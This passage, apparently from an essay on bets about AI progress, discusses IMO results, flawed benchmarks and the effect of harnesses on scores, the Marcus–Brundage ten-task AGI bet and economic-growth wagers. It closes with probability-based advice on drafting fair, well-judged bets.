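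Events have partly supported both sides. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad in Shanghai. Its August review (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reported that several AI systems had scored a perfect 42, but judged that AI agents were still very far from organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Christiano lost on the gold medal but was right about the hardest problem, which by his definition is usually the sixth. No AI is known to have solved it in the contests up to 2025, and the perfect scores came one year later.

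It is less clear what the 2025 medals added. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. On this view, the medal depended on which problems came up. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) pointed out that a specialised system had already solved four of the six 2024 problems.

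*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts more weight on the method. Both companies used language models that wrote ordinary prose, and OpenAI said its model had no tools and wasn't built for the Olympiad. Christiano had expected that if an AI won gold, it would be a traditional theorem prover in a year with easy problems. The two assessments are compatible, because the method did change even though the medal was a poor measure of how much harder a problem AI could now solve.

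The medals are weak evidence for the scaling hypothesis because OpenAI credited reinforcement learning and longer computation when answering, and Google also described new training techniques. The medals also do not show that simple reasoning failures had gone away, since the best model on BrainBench was still making them in 2026.

### Caplan's midterms

Barnett switched sides for his next bet. In January 2023 Caplan tested ChatGPT on one of his economics midterms and gave it a D, as he reported on Bet On It. He then bet Barnett that no AI would earn A's on at least five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later Caplan gave GPT-4 an A on the same midterm.

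One A doesn't meet the terms, which require an A on at least five of six exams. A model with a 60% chance of an A on each exam would do that only 23% of the time. At 80% the figure is 66%, and at 95% it is 97%. Requiring several exams protects Caplan against a lucky result, whereas the one-in-ten rule helped Alexander in his bet on pictures. Caplan marks the exams himself and has money on the outcome, but the A he gave GPT-4 suggests he can grade against his own interest. Neither party to the bet appears to have announced a settlement, so it still seems to be open, with more than two years left.

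### When the test is wrong

Barnett learned that tests can be too lenient. DeepMind's paper on its programming system AlphaCode had shown that an incorrect program could pass all the APPS tests for a problem. Tests can also be too strict, as happened in 2026 with a much more prominent benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real problems in open-source software, and then runs tests on the repaired program. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones make up at least

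$$0.594 \times 0.276 \approx 16\%$$

of the whole set. A model that fixed every problem correctly, without knowing which solution the tests expected, might therefore score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could push their scores up. A bettor who had chosen a threshold of 90% would have been betting partly on memorised answers.

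FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of them and published a corrected version in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). Some errors matter more than others, but if the answer key is wrong for a fraction *e* of the problems, a perfect mathematician can score no more than 1 − *e*. The hardest tier, Tier 4, also shrank from 50 problems to 43. A bet made in 2025 on "the Tier 4 score" would now need a ruling on which version counts.

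That ruling might not change the winner. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, or 42 of the 43 problems. Errors in the original set can explain only part of a difference that large. Such errors would matter much more in a bet decided by a few percentage points.

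A model's score can depend as much on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test, as on the questions. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve, and leaves it to work out what to do. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working context.

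The Next Web (September 2026) ran the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The headline is a little unfair, since the same harness would presumably help a weaker model much less, and the best score on the benchmark had been about 0.5% in March. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, but someone who wants to know what a customer can get from the product could reasonably prefer 99.9%. If two people had bet, without naming a harness, on whether any model would pass 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by that date, each could have cited an official score to claim the money.

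## How can a bet on broad competence be judged?

Marcus thinks high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general intelligence, so he has offered several bets on AGI itself. To settle such a bet, somebody has to decide whether a machine is competent at nearly everything. Elon Musk ignored two of these offers, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a similar bet in December 2024. A panel may therefore have to decide in 2028 whether a machine has written a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

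### Two offers to Elon Musk

In 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered him the $100,000 bet that he later mentioned to Alexander. The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters brought the total to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, listed five tests that Marcus had compiled with Davis. An AI would have to pass at least three:

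- watch films and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read novels and reliably answer the same sort of questions, going beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or a conversation with a non-expert
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a program can check

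The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on his website, but Musk never answered.

Musk may have passed up a good bet. In a passage from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 61422* (2022) that appears on the wiki page *Gary Marcus*, Alexander noted that Metaculus forecasters thought Musk would probably win if he accepted. By January 2025 they gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Musk needed only three of the five tests, so he could have won without a robot cook. The Metaculus question probably covers the same five tests, since "more than two" matches that threshold.

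The second offer was much safer for Marcus. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus told Musk in an open letter in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't reply to that either, and his staff didn't answer the Wall Street Journal's questions about it.

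Marcus wrote that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken the bet. He understood the claim to mean that AI would do any intellectual work any human can do, so he could win by finding a single exception. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of intellectual work and an AI has a 99.9% chance of mastering each, independently of the others. It would have only a 37% chance of mastering them all.

Musk could have meant only that an AI would be smarter overall than any one human. No person is the best at everything, so such an AI could still do some things worse than the best specialists. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, graded Musk's claim "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make the claim difficult to evaluate, but a judge would have needed a firmer answer to award $10 million.

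Taelin, who set the A::B puzzle, avoided this difficulty by defining AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) as well as he does. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have such an algorithm by the end of 2025. The review graded that forecast false. His definition is easy to apply, but a program that can't follow a film could still meet it.

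### The ten tasks

The bet with Brundage combines the two lists that Marcus drew up for Musk. It leaves out physical tasks such as cooking, because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
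2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations (invented facts).
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, on the same terms as in 2022.
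7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, also with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, again with little or no human involvement.
10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form suitable for symbolic checking.

They later clarified two of the tasks. The biographies and obituaries must match the length and quality of obituaries in The New York Times. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task and discussed it with Davis. The bettors then narrowed it to proofs that rely on results in libraries of formal mathematics, or that need only limited extra reading. They left the page limit for that reading to be announced. The AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

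This makes the proofs easier, but the pass mark is all 20. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would reach it only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would reach it 82% of the time. The judges have final discretion, so they could decide that 19 is enough.

### What the odds reveal

The loser gives money to a charity that the winner chooses. Marcus would give $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. Brundage therefore breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, and Marcus breaks even if his is about 9%.

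In an update to the post, the two attribute the odds to Brundage's strong confidence and advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They are right, since accepting the bet shows only that Marcus puts his chances of winning at 9% or more.

The stakes are also weaker evidence about Brundage than they seem. Both men have promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so the outcome only decides who picks the charities. Let *v* be the value to Brundage of a dollar given to Marcus's charity, relative to a dollar given to his own. Compared with each man giving to his own choice, winning is worth $2,000(1 − *v*) to Brundage and losing costs him $20,000(1 − *v*). The break-even probability is still 91%, but losing costs him only the equivalent of $4,000 if he thinks Marcus's charity is 80% as good as his own, and he probably has more at stake in his reputation.

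### Why Brundage needs a masterpiece or a discovery

Only seven of the ten tasks don't mention a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Even if AI can do all seven, Brundage still needs one of the other three. Suppose the seven are certain and each of the three has an independent probability *r*. To break even, he needs

$$1 - (1-r)^3 = \frac{10}{11}, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 55\%$$

If each of the seven has a 95% chance instead, *r* has to be about 73%, or about 86% if each has a 90% chance. The three probably aren't independent, since an AI that can write a great novel may well be able to write a great screenplay. That usually lowers his chances, because when he needs only one of them, a second success doesn't help him.

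Several readers told Marcus and Brundage that these three tasks require much more than AGI, because hardly any people can do them. One wanted to take Marcus's side even if Brundage needed only six or seven tasks to win. With a threshold of seven, Brundage could have won without any prize-calibre work.

### Judging calibre

The judges may take as long as they need, "perhaps months", and consult anyone they like. That may be long enough to judge books. Pulitzer juries also judge new work fairly quickly, although they only have to compare the year's entries, while this panel has to decide whether a book meets an absolute standard. Oscars for writing go to films that have been produced and released, but the panel will have to judge the AI's screenplay from the page unless somebody films it.

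The discovery is the hardest to judge quickly. Other scientists must confirm the result, and a paradigm shifts only when they change how they work. Nobel committees often wait decades. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in 2020, and two of its developers shared in the chemistry prize in 2024, which was unusually fast. A discovery made in December 2027 would be only months old when the judges considered it, so they could do little more than ask leading scientists whether they expect it to matter.

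For books and screenplays, one reader suggested a blind test in which judges read unfamiliar works, some by AI and some by award-winning writers. The AI would pass if the judges grouped one of its texts with the prizewinners. Hiding the authorship is a good idea because many judges would mark down a novel if they knew a machine had written it, and a few might mark it up.

But one success is too few, because an AI with three entries would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through if the judges were effectively tossing a coin over each text. The test also needs ordinary published novels as a control. If the panel can't distinguish those from the prizewinners, its approval of the AI's novel isn't evidence of Pulitzer calibre.

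Another reader saw a similar problem in the whole list, since anyone can get one brief without invented cases by luck. The novel and code tasks explicitly require reliability, but the brief task does not. The panel could interpret it as requiring a high success rate, and Marcus would surely object to a lower rate.

### How separate may the systems be?

The terms rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring, because people also need to study screenplays before they can write a great one. A single model with different instructions and tools for each task would surely count, but eight programs each built from scratch for one task would not. A reader suggested that something like AlphaFold could make the Nobel-calibre discovery, but a program that only predicts protein shapes looks like the kind of bespoke system the terms exclude.

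It is less clear who would win if one company's model did five tasks and a rival's did three others. The post refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so Brundage could claim a win. But Marcus could reply that neither model was general, and the judges may rule on how general the systems are.

The cost allowance helps in judging the bet. Each task should be feasible on a modest budget, and the post suggests about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work. This presumably excludes the cost of training the underlying model, which is far higher. On that reading, if engineers need a year to adapt a general model to video games, the result is too specialised to count.

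The allowance fits the creative tasks less well. Ten person-weeks is a lot of help for a book that an AI must write with "little or no human involvement", so the time is presumably for preparing the software, not editing the prose. If a draft novel cost $100 in computation (an invented figure), the million-dollar budget would cover 10,000 drafts. A person could read only about 80 of them in ten weeks (400 hours), so the AI would have to do most of the choosing.

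Marcus and Brundage also ask what is technically feasible by the deadline, and tell the judges not to fail a task just because nobody has built a system for it. This protects Brundage if a task has no commercial value. But the judges have to estimate how well a system that doesn't exist would have done. It would be much easier to run the missing trials in early 2028, using only models that existed at the deadline.

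### The tasks in late 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Marcus (2026) wrote the same day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the answer, and some of the tasks look much closer to being achieved than others.

Brundage's best evidence is on video games and comes from ARC-AGI-3's game-like worlds, where Astra scored 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the harness used for the 99.9% score lets Astra keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

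This score is more relevant to the bet than the lower one on the Standard harness, because the terms allow tailoring. But ARC Prize points out that its worlds are closed and follow fixed rules, while the bet covers "almost any new video game". That includes fast three-dimensional games with long stories, so a panel would need to try several recent releases.

Astra also shows why this bet can't settle the argument about architecture. ARC Prize found that the model wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of the game worlds, and Marcus called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" for his long campaign for symbolic world models. The bet is only about what AI can do, so he could lose it and still claim he was right about how AI would do it.

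The evidence on legal briefs comes from a company with an interest in the result. Live Science quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, as saying that Astra approaches legal work like "a discerning lawyer" and notices unsupported assumptions. His praise appeared in OpenAI's announcement and includes no rate of invented cases. Still, this requirement should be one of the easier ones to meet, because software can look up every citation before the model submits a brief. A reader of the original post thought such a checker might be enough for both the briefs and the obituaries.

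Obituaries are harder to check because facts about a life are scattered over many sources. If an obituary contains 60 factual claims and the AI gets each right 99% of the time, only 55% of its obituaries will be free of errors. At 99.9%, the figure is 94%. But the bet forbids only "obvious" hallucinations, so a wrong middle name might not matter. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, October 2026) still described confident wrong answers as a weakness of current AI.

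The films and novels used in the test have to be new. Alexander insisted on a novel that people hadn't discussed, because a model might otherwise repeat what reviewers wrote. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, which is two years after the bet ends. Films also require the model to follow pictures, speech and timing for two hours. A reader of Marcus's blog with long experience of analysing films thinks people underestimate how difficult this is. Good benchmark scores in other fields are weak evidence that a model can do it. A proper test would use films released after the model's training.

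Viewers also disagree about films. One reader mentioned an argument over whether *No Country for Old Men* implies that the killer murders the hero's wife. Marcus, who isn't a judge, replied that if he were, he would accept an answer that called the question hard and gave reasons on each side.

Astra is strong at coding, but the task as worded may be stricter than the bettors intended. If a model left an average of one bug in every 10,000 lines, only about 37% of its 10,000-line programs would have no bugs. Professionals don't reliably meet this standard either. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says that Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, a browser engine that Google's engineers maintain with great care. Testers can rarely prove that no bugs remain, so the panel will probably have to settle for a program that works well over a long trial.

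The difficulty of the code also varies. A reader pointed out that a compiler is much harder to write than a blogging site of the same length. Even a less demanding project than either can go wrong. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web interface for an economic model. The interface worked but had too many inaccuracies and gaps for the writer to use. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at this task on the first try by the end of 2026, and 50% by late 2027.

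The proof task may be one of Brundage's safer ones. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 90% chance of being done before 2030, apparently in its original, harder form. A program can check the formal proofs, but the panel would still need mathematicians to confirm that each formal statement means the same as the original theorem. Astra's score on FrontierMath shows it can solve very hard problems, but translating another person's proof is a different skill.

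*Hurtling through 2026*, a writer's check of forecasts, provides the nearest evidence on books and screenplays. One forecast was that AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure of at least ten hours, or a visual novel, that matched or beat an admired example. The writer consulted the AI models Sol and Fable, whose answers agreed that this clearly hadn't happened yet. Their answers are weak evidence of literary quality, but a good ten-hour text game is probably easier to produce than a Pulitzer-calibre novel.

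Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AI was "nowhere near" the creativity of the best scientists and artists. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him at length and agrees. But Hassabis's standard was a new genre of art or a new theory of physics. A screenplay can win an Oscar without inventing a genre, so his standard fits the discovery task better.

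AI may be getting closer to making scientific discoveries. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a physicist who gave a model a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later. The physicist reportedly thought that humanity might never have solved it. This account is secondhand and comes from the model's maker. A person also chose the problem, and Hassabis considers finding the right question much harder than answering it. AI's most impressive results might also be in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. If so, the panel would have to decide whether a great theorem is a "Nobel-caliber scientific discovery".

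### The forecasts, and what a win would prove

About a week after the bet, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. By that estimate, Brundage's expected loss would have been about $16,000 if the donations were ordinary stakes. In September 2025, Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* listed a related market that gave a 28% chance of any AI solving more than four of the tasks that year. Marcus had predicted that no single system would.

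The 17% figure is old and may have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated AI's progress over the previous 18 months. But this doesn't help Brundage much unless the progress extends to prize-calibre work. Marcus is probably still the favourite, because Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks, and three look very doubtful.

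Tom's Guide reports that by October 2026 Hassabis, an optimist, had moved his estimate for AGI to 2028 or 2029. That is after the bet's deadline, which favours Marcus. But Hassabis's definition of AGI includes physical skills, so AI could do eight of the ten tasks before he would call it AGI. Brundage doesn't seem to have said recently how he rates his chances.

Marcus wrote in 2026 that AGI won't arrive this decade, and that statement is a much better guide to his confidence than the odds. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he complained after Astra's launch that people were announcing AGI without defining it. The bet partly supplies a definition, since both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality.

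Marcus may find it hard to keep to that agreement if he loses. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) argues that doing well on individual tasks isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and contrasts real generality with success on "fixed or curated task batteries". The bet's ten tasks, chosen in 2024, are also a curated battery. Marcus could answer that strong evidence need not be sufficient, and that new films and unfamiliar games demand more flexibility than a fixed set of exam questions.

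## What terms does a fair bet need?

In a fair bet, both sides accept the test before anyone knows the result, each has a real chance of losing, and the result bears on the claim they disagree about. Marcus and Brundage's bet will depend on a panel's opinion of a screenplay. A bet on simple reasoning can use a more objective test, because questions such as "Where are the keys?" usually have a right answer.

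Both sides of a fair bet need a real chance of losing, and Marcus's 2022 offer on GPT-4 left him almost none. The result should also bear on the disagreement, which is easier to overlook. Two people who disagree about whether language models can reason could bet on OpenAI's revenue, but the loser would have no reason to change his mind about reasoning. Before agreeing to a bet, each side could write down what they would conclude if they lost. If either side would conclude very little, they should look for another test.

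### Repairing Ann and Ben's bet

In the imaginary bet between Ann and Ben, Ann wins if some publicly available model gets at least 90 of Carla's 100 counting questions right by the end of 2023. Even if all three trust each other, they could easily end up arguing.

The word "some" lets Ann ask to test one model after another. That would raise her chance of a lucky pass, as testing several image generators did for Alexander. Ann should therefore name a single model before she sees any questions. The choice should be hers because her claim is about what the best models can do, and Ben would naturally pick a bad one.

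"Publicly available" needs a definition too, because companies sometimes announce a model long before most people can use it. The terms could require that anyone with a paid account be able to use the model on the day of the test. Carla should also record the exact version, since a company can change the model without changing the product's name.

"By the end of 2023" has a similar problem to "some" because it allows repeated tests. If Carla repeats the test every month with new questions, a model with a 5% chance of passing each time has about a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. A single test on a fixed date removes these extra chances.

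Ann and Ben said nothing about tools. Changing the harness, the software that runs the model, can greatly change a model's score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, so they need to specify the software as well as the model. If they disagree about what customers can get done, the model should have every tool that customers have. If they disagree about what the network itself can do, Carla should turn off the tools and let it write out its reasoning. They also need a generous limit on time and money, because a model that reaches the limit before answering has not given a wrong answer.

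One answer per question is the simplest rule on attempts. A rule that counts the majority of three answers sounds neutral, but a model that is right 80% of the time on each independent attempt will have a correct majority on about

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 90\%$$

of the questions. Ann would benefit from this rule and Ben might not notice.

### Who writes the questions, and who marks them?

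Carla shouldn't write, ask and mark all the questions herself. She might have a favourite kind of question, as Davis and Aaronson did when they tested GPT-4. Ann and Ben could each choose a writer, and Carla could take half the test from each. Neither writer should try the questions on a model first. If the questions are new, Ann and Ben won't have to argue about whether the model saw them in training.

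Ben's writer may want to include trick questions. That is fine as long as people can answer them correctly, which a screening test can check. Suppose five adults answer each question, and Carla keeps only the ones that all five get right. A clear question that 95% of people answer correctly has a 77% chance of being kept (0.95⁵), while an ambiguous one that only 60% answer as the writer intended has an 8% chance. Carla will lose some good questions this way, so the writers should produce extras.

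The five screeners can't also provide the human baseline, because Carla kept only the questions they all answered correctly. She needs a second group of people, who should answer under the same conditions as the model and have a reason to pay attention.

Markers shouldn't know which answers came from the model, because a stake in the result can bias their judgment, as may have happened with Alexander's robot farmer. Short written answers are easier to mark, and Carla can hide their origin by copying only the final answers from the model and the human volunteers into one list. The writers should give her a sealed answer key before the test.

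Some disputes will still need a judge. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes an unusual arrangement in which the economist Bryan Caplan judges his own bet. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if the world economy in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

Caplan is both a bettor and the judge, which could favor him over Karnofsky. The terms partly compensate for this, because Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that one of the conditions was met, and Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics miss. Caplan also named three backup judges in order of priority. If either bettor dies or becomes incapacitated, nobody pays, but a backup judge still declares a winner. Strangers who want to bet should also name backup judges, but choose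 someone neutral as the first judge.

### How many questions?

Even a perfectly run test can give the wrong result by luck. If a model has a probability *p* of answering each question correctly, its chance of getting at least *m* right out of *n* is

$$P = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table uses a pass mark of 85% and assumes that the questions are independent.

| Model's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 20 questions | Chance of passing with 200 questions |
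| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 41% | 4% |
| 85% | 65% | 55% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% |

With 20 questions, a model that isn't good enough passes two times in five, so Ben could reasonably call a pass luck. With 200 questions, a lucky pass would be quite unlikely. If the model's accuracy is almost exactly at the pass mark, no test size helps much, but in that case neither side was far wrong.

Suppose Ann and Ben want no more than a 5% chance that a weak model with accuracy *p₁* passes, and no more than a 5% chance that a strong model with accuracy *p₂* fails. With a suitable pass mark, they need roughly

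$$n = \left(1.645 \times \frac{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + \sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_2 - p_1}\right)^2$$

questions. To separate 80% from 90%, that comes to about 130. To separate 83% from 87%, it comes to more than 850. Bettors who disagree by only a few percentage points probably can't afford to find out who is right.

These numbers are too optimistic if the questions resemble each other. A writer in a hurry could write one story about frogs on a log and change the animals four times. Say the 200 questions are really 40 groups of five, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of questions by

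$$1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.5 = 3$$

so Carla would have the equivalent of about 67 questions. The model that is right 80% of the time would then pass about one time in six, not one in 25. A limit on questions with the same structure costs nothing and protects both sides.

### A bet on explosive growth

One carefully drafted recent bet on AI is about the economy. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed terms in two days on X, and three other people joined them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the agreement. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% probability of explosive growth.

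The document specifies the exact government series, including its code, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). It also measures growth from the highest level reached at least a year earlier, not just from the same quarter of the previous year. Suppose output per person is 100, falls to 85 in a recession, and is back at 99 a year later. That is growth of more than 16% in a year, but nobody would call it an AI boom, and the rule excludes it because output is still below its earlier peak.

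Another clause defines "per capita" as counting only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. This precaution may seem excessive, but it added only one sentence to the terms.

The BEA revises its figures, so the bettors also agreed which estimate counts. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Anything above 15.5% settles the bet immediately, and later revisions don't reopen it. The margin might be too narrow, because first estimates could easily be wrong by more than half a percentage point in an economy changing that fast. But a rule for close calls only needs both sides to accept that risk in advance, and they did.

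Small differences in definition could decide this bet. In October 2026, Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* described an extreme scenario from Anthropic in which annual US growth reaches 15%. That figure is for the whole economy, so if the population grew by 0.5% a year, growth per person would be about 14.4%. MacAskill's side would then narrowly lose, even though this looks like the world they predicted. The article also describes the economy as doubling roughly every four and a half years, which implies annual growth of nearly 17%, enough for MacAskill's side to win.

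The weakest clause concerns disputes. If the BEA abandons the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the parties haven't chosen one. Such problems with official statistics are most likely during explosive growth, because so many goods would be new. The parties will have to agree on an arbiter when up to $240,000 depends on the choice and each side has a good idea of how the candidates would rule. They could avoid this by naming an arbiter and two substitutes today.

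Despite its title, the bet doesn't require AI to cause the growth. The omission seems harmless, since the US economy last grew this fast during the Second World War. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) takes Moll's side but calls the disagreement genuine and important. The bet tests that disagreement, but it is much weaker evidence about reasoning failures, because a model could stop making them and still not transform the economy by 2033.

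### Seventeen ways to lose

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet of $5,000 that the economy would still be basically normal in three years. People who predict an imminent upheaval, argued deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, should bear the burden of proof. He listed 17 conditions and promised to pay if even one was false on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces them all. They include:

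- unemployment no higher than 18%
- real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026
- the S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its level at that time
- productivity growth of no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years
- no occupational category that has lost half its jobs

Each condition is very lenient, and one trader pointed out that deBoer would still win with 17% unemployment. But he needs all of them. If each had an independent 97% chance of holding, they would all hold only

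$$0.97^{17} \approx 60\%$$

of the time. If deBoer had allowed himself two failures, the figure would be about 99%.

Manifold's traders also put his chance at 60% at one point. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* prices each of the 17 conditions separately, from 71% to 92%. If the conditions were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be the product of those prices, about 8%. That chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely condition, which is 71%. A joint price of 60% is close to that maximum, so the traders apparently expect the conditions to fail together or not at all, which makes sense because a collapse in employment would also affect wages and incomes. Some of the separate prices are probably too low, though. One trader thought almost every condition had less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing.

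At these prices, the condition about occupations is the least likely to hold. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling warned that deBoer could lose because some tiny category went from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The bet didn't define "category," and traders disagreed about whether it meant a broad group or a single occupation, such as interpreters and translators. The definition could decide the bet. If every category had a 0.1% chance of halving, at least one would halve about 2% of the time with 22 broad groups, but 55% of the time with 800 narrow occupations.

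A comment under Kling's essay, evidently from deBoer, explains why the limits are so wide. He found it hard to set thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't breach, and noted that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier. The difficulty is real, but widening every limit also lets him win after an enormous disruption, so his victory wouldn't show that the economy had stayed normal.

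Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes Alexander's reply. His median date for AGI was the early 2030s, and he thought the economic effects might take a few more years. He would make the same bet for 2036. In an interview that month, deBoer complained that this was a typical retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The bet remained unsettled.

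His complaint is fair against anyone who had predicted mass unemployment within three years, but there is no sign that Alexander had. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander suggests a naive estimate of about ten years for AI to spread through the economy, compared with about 20 for the personal computer. A bet that ends in 2029 hardly tests that view. A guide on LessWrong argues that people should generally either accept a bet or change their beliefs until they no longer want to accept it. Alexander didn't need to do either, because he could already have expected deBoer to win. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning the 2029 bet, but expected many or all of its conditions to fail within six to eight years.

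The bettors couldn't simply change the date to 2036. Over ten years, ordinary growth of just over 3% a year would push GDP past the 35% limit, and deBoer would lose even if AI had no effect. They would have to adjust every limit that depends on time. It would be easier to choose three or four measures, name the data series for each, and require most of them to stay within their limits for deBoer to win.

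### Waiting, paying and the end of the world

Long bets are expensive if the money sits idle. Suppose both sides put their stakes into an account that pays no interest, although they could earn a real return *r* elsewhere. After *T* years, a bettor who stakes *S* to win *W* breaks even only if the chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{S}{S+W} \times (1+r)^T$$

At 5% a year for seven years, the extra factor is about 1.41. In the growth bet, this would raise the implied probability for MacAskill's side from 20% to 28%. Moll's would rise from 80% to 113%, so even if he were certain to win, he would end up with less than if he had invested his stake. The growth bettors were therefore right to avoid an idle escrow account. They rely on honour and reputation instead, and adjust the amounts for inflation. An account that invests the stakes and credits each side with its own returns would also have worked.

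Long Bets, a registry run by the Long Now Foundation, sends winnings to charity. Its fees and terms make delay costly. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, jefftk calculated that a donor who is 60% confident of winning does no better than with a normal charitable fund if the bet lasts six years, and worse if it lasts longer. At 90% confidence, that point comes at 32 years. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern thinks the registry should close.

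Another remedy is to divide the wait into shorter periods. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts. In *Tamay's Shortform* (Tamay, 2022), Besiroglu had earlier described a procedure for people who disagree about a distant event and don't want to wait for it. Each contract could be settled by the change in the odds. Suppose Ann pays Ben $30 for a claim that pays $100 if the event happens. If they agree two years later that the claim is worth $50, Ben pays her $20 and they start again. This only works if they can agree on the new price or have a market to consult.

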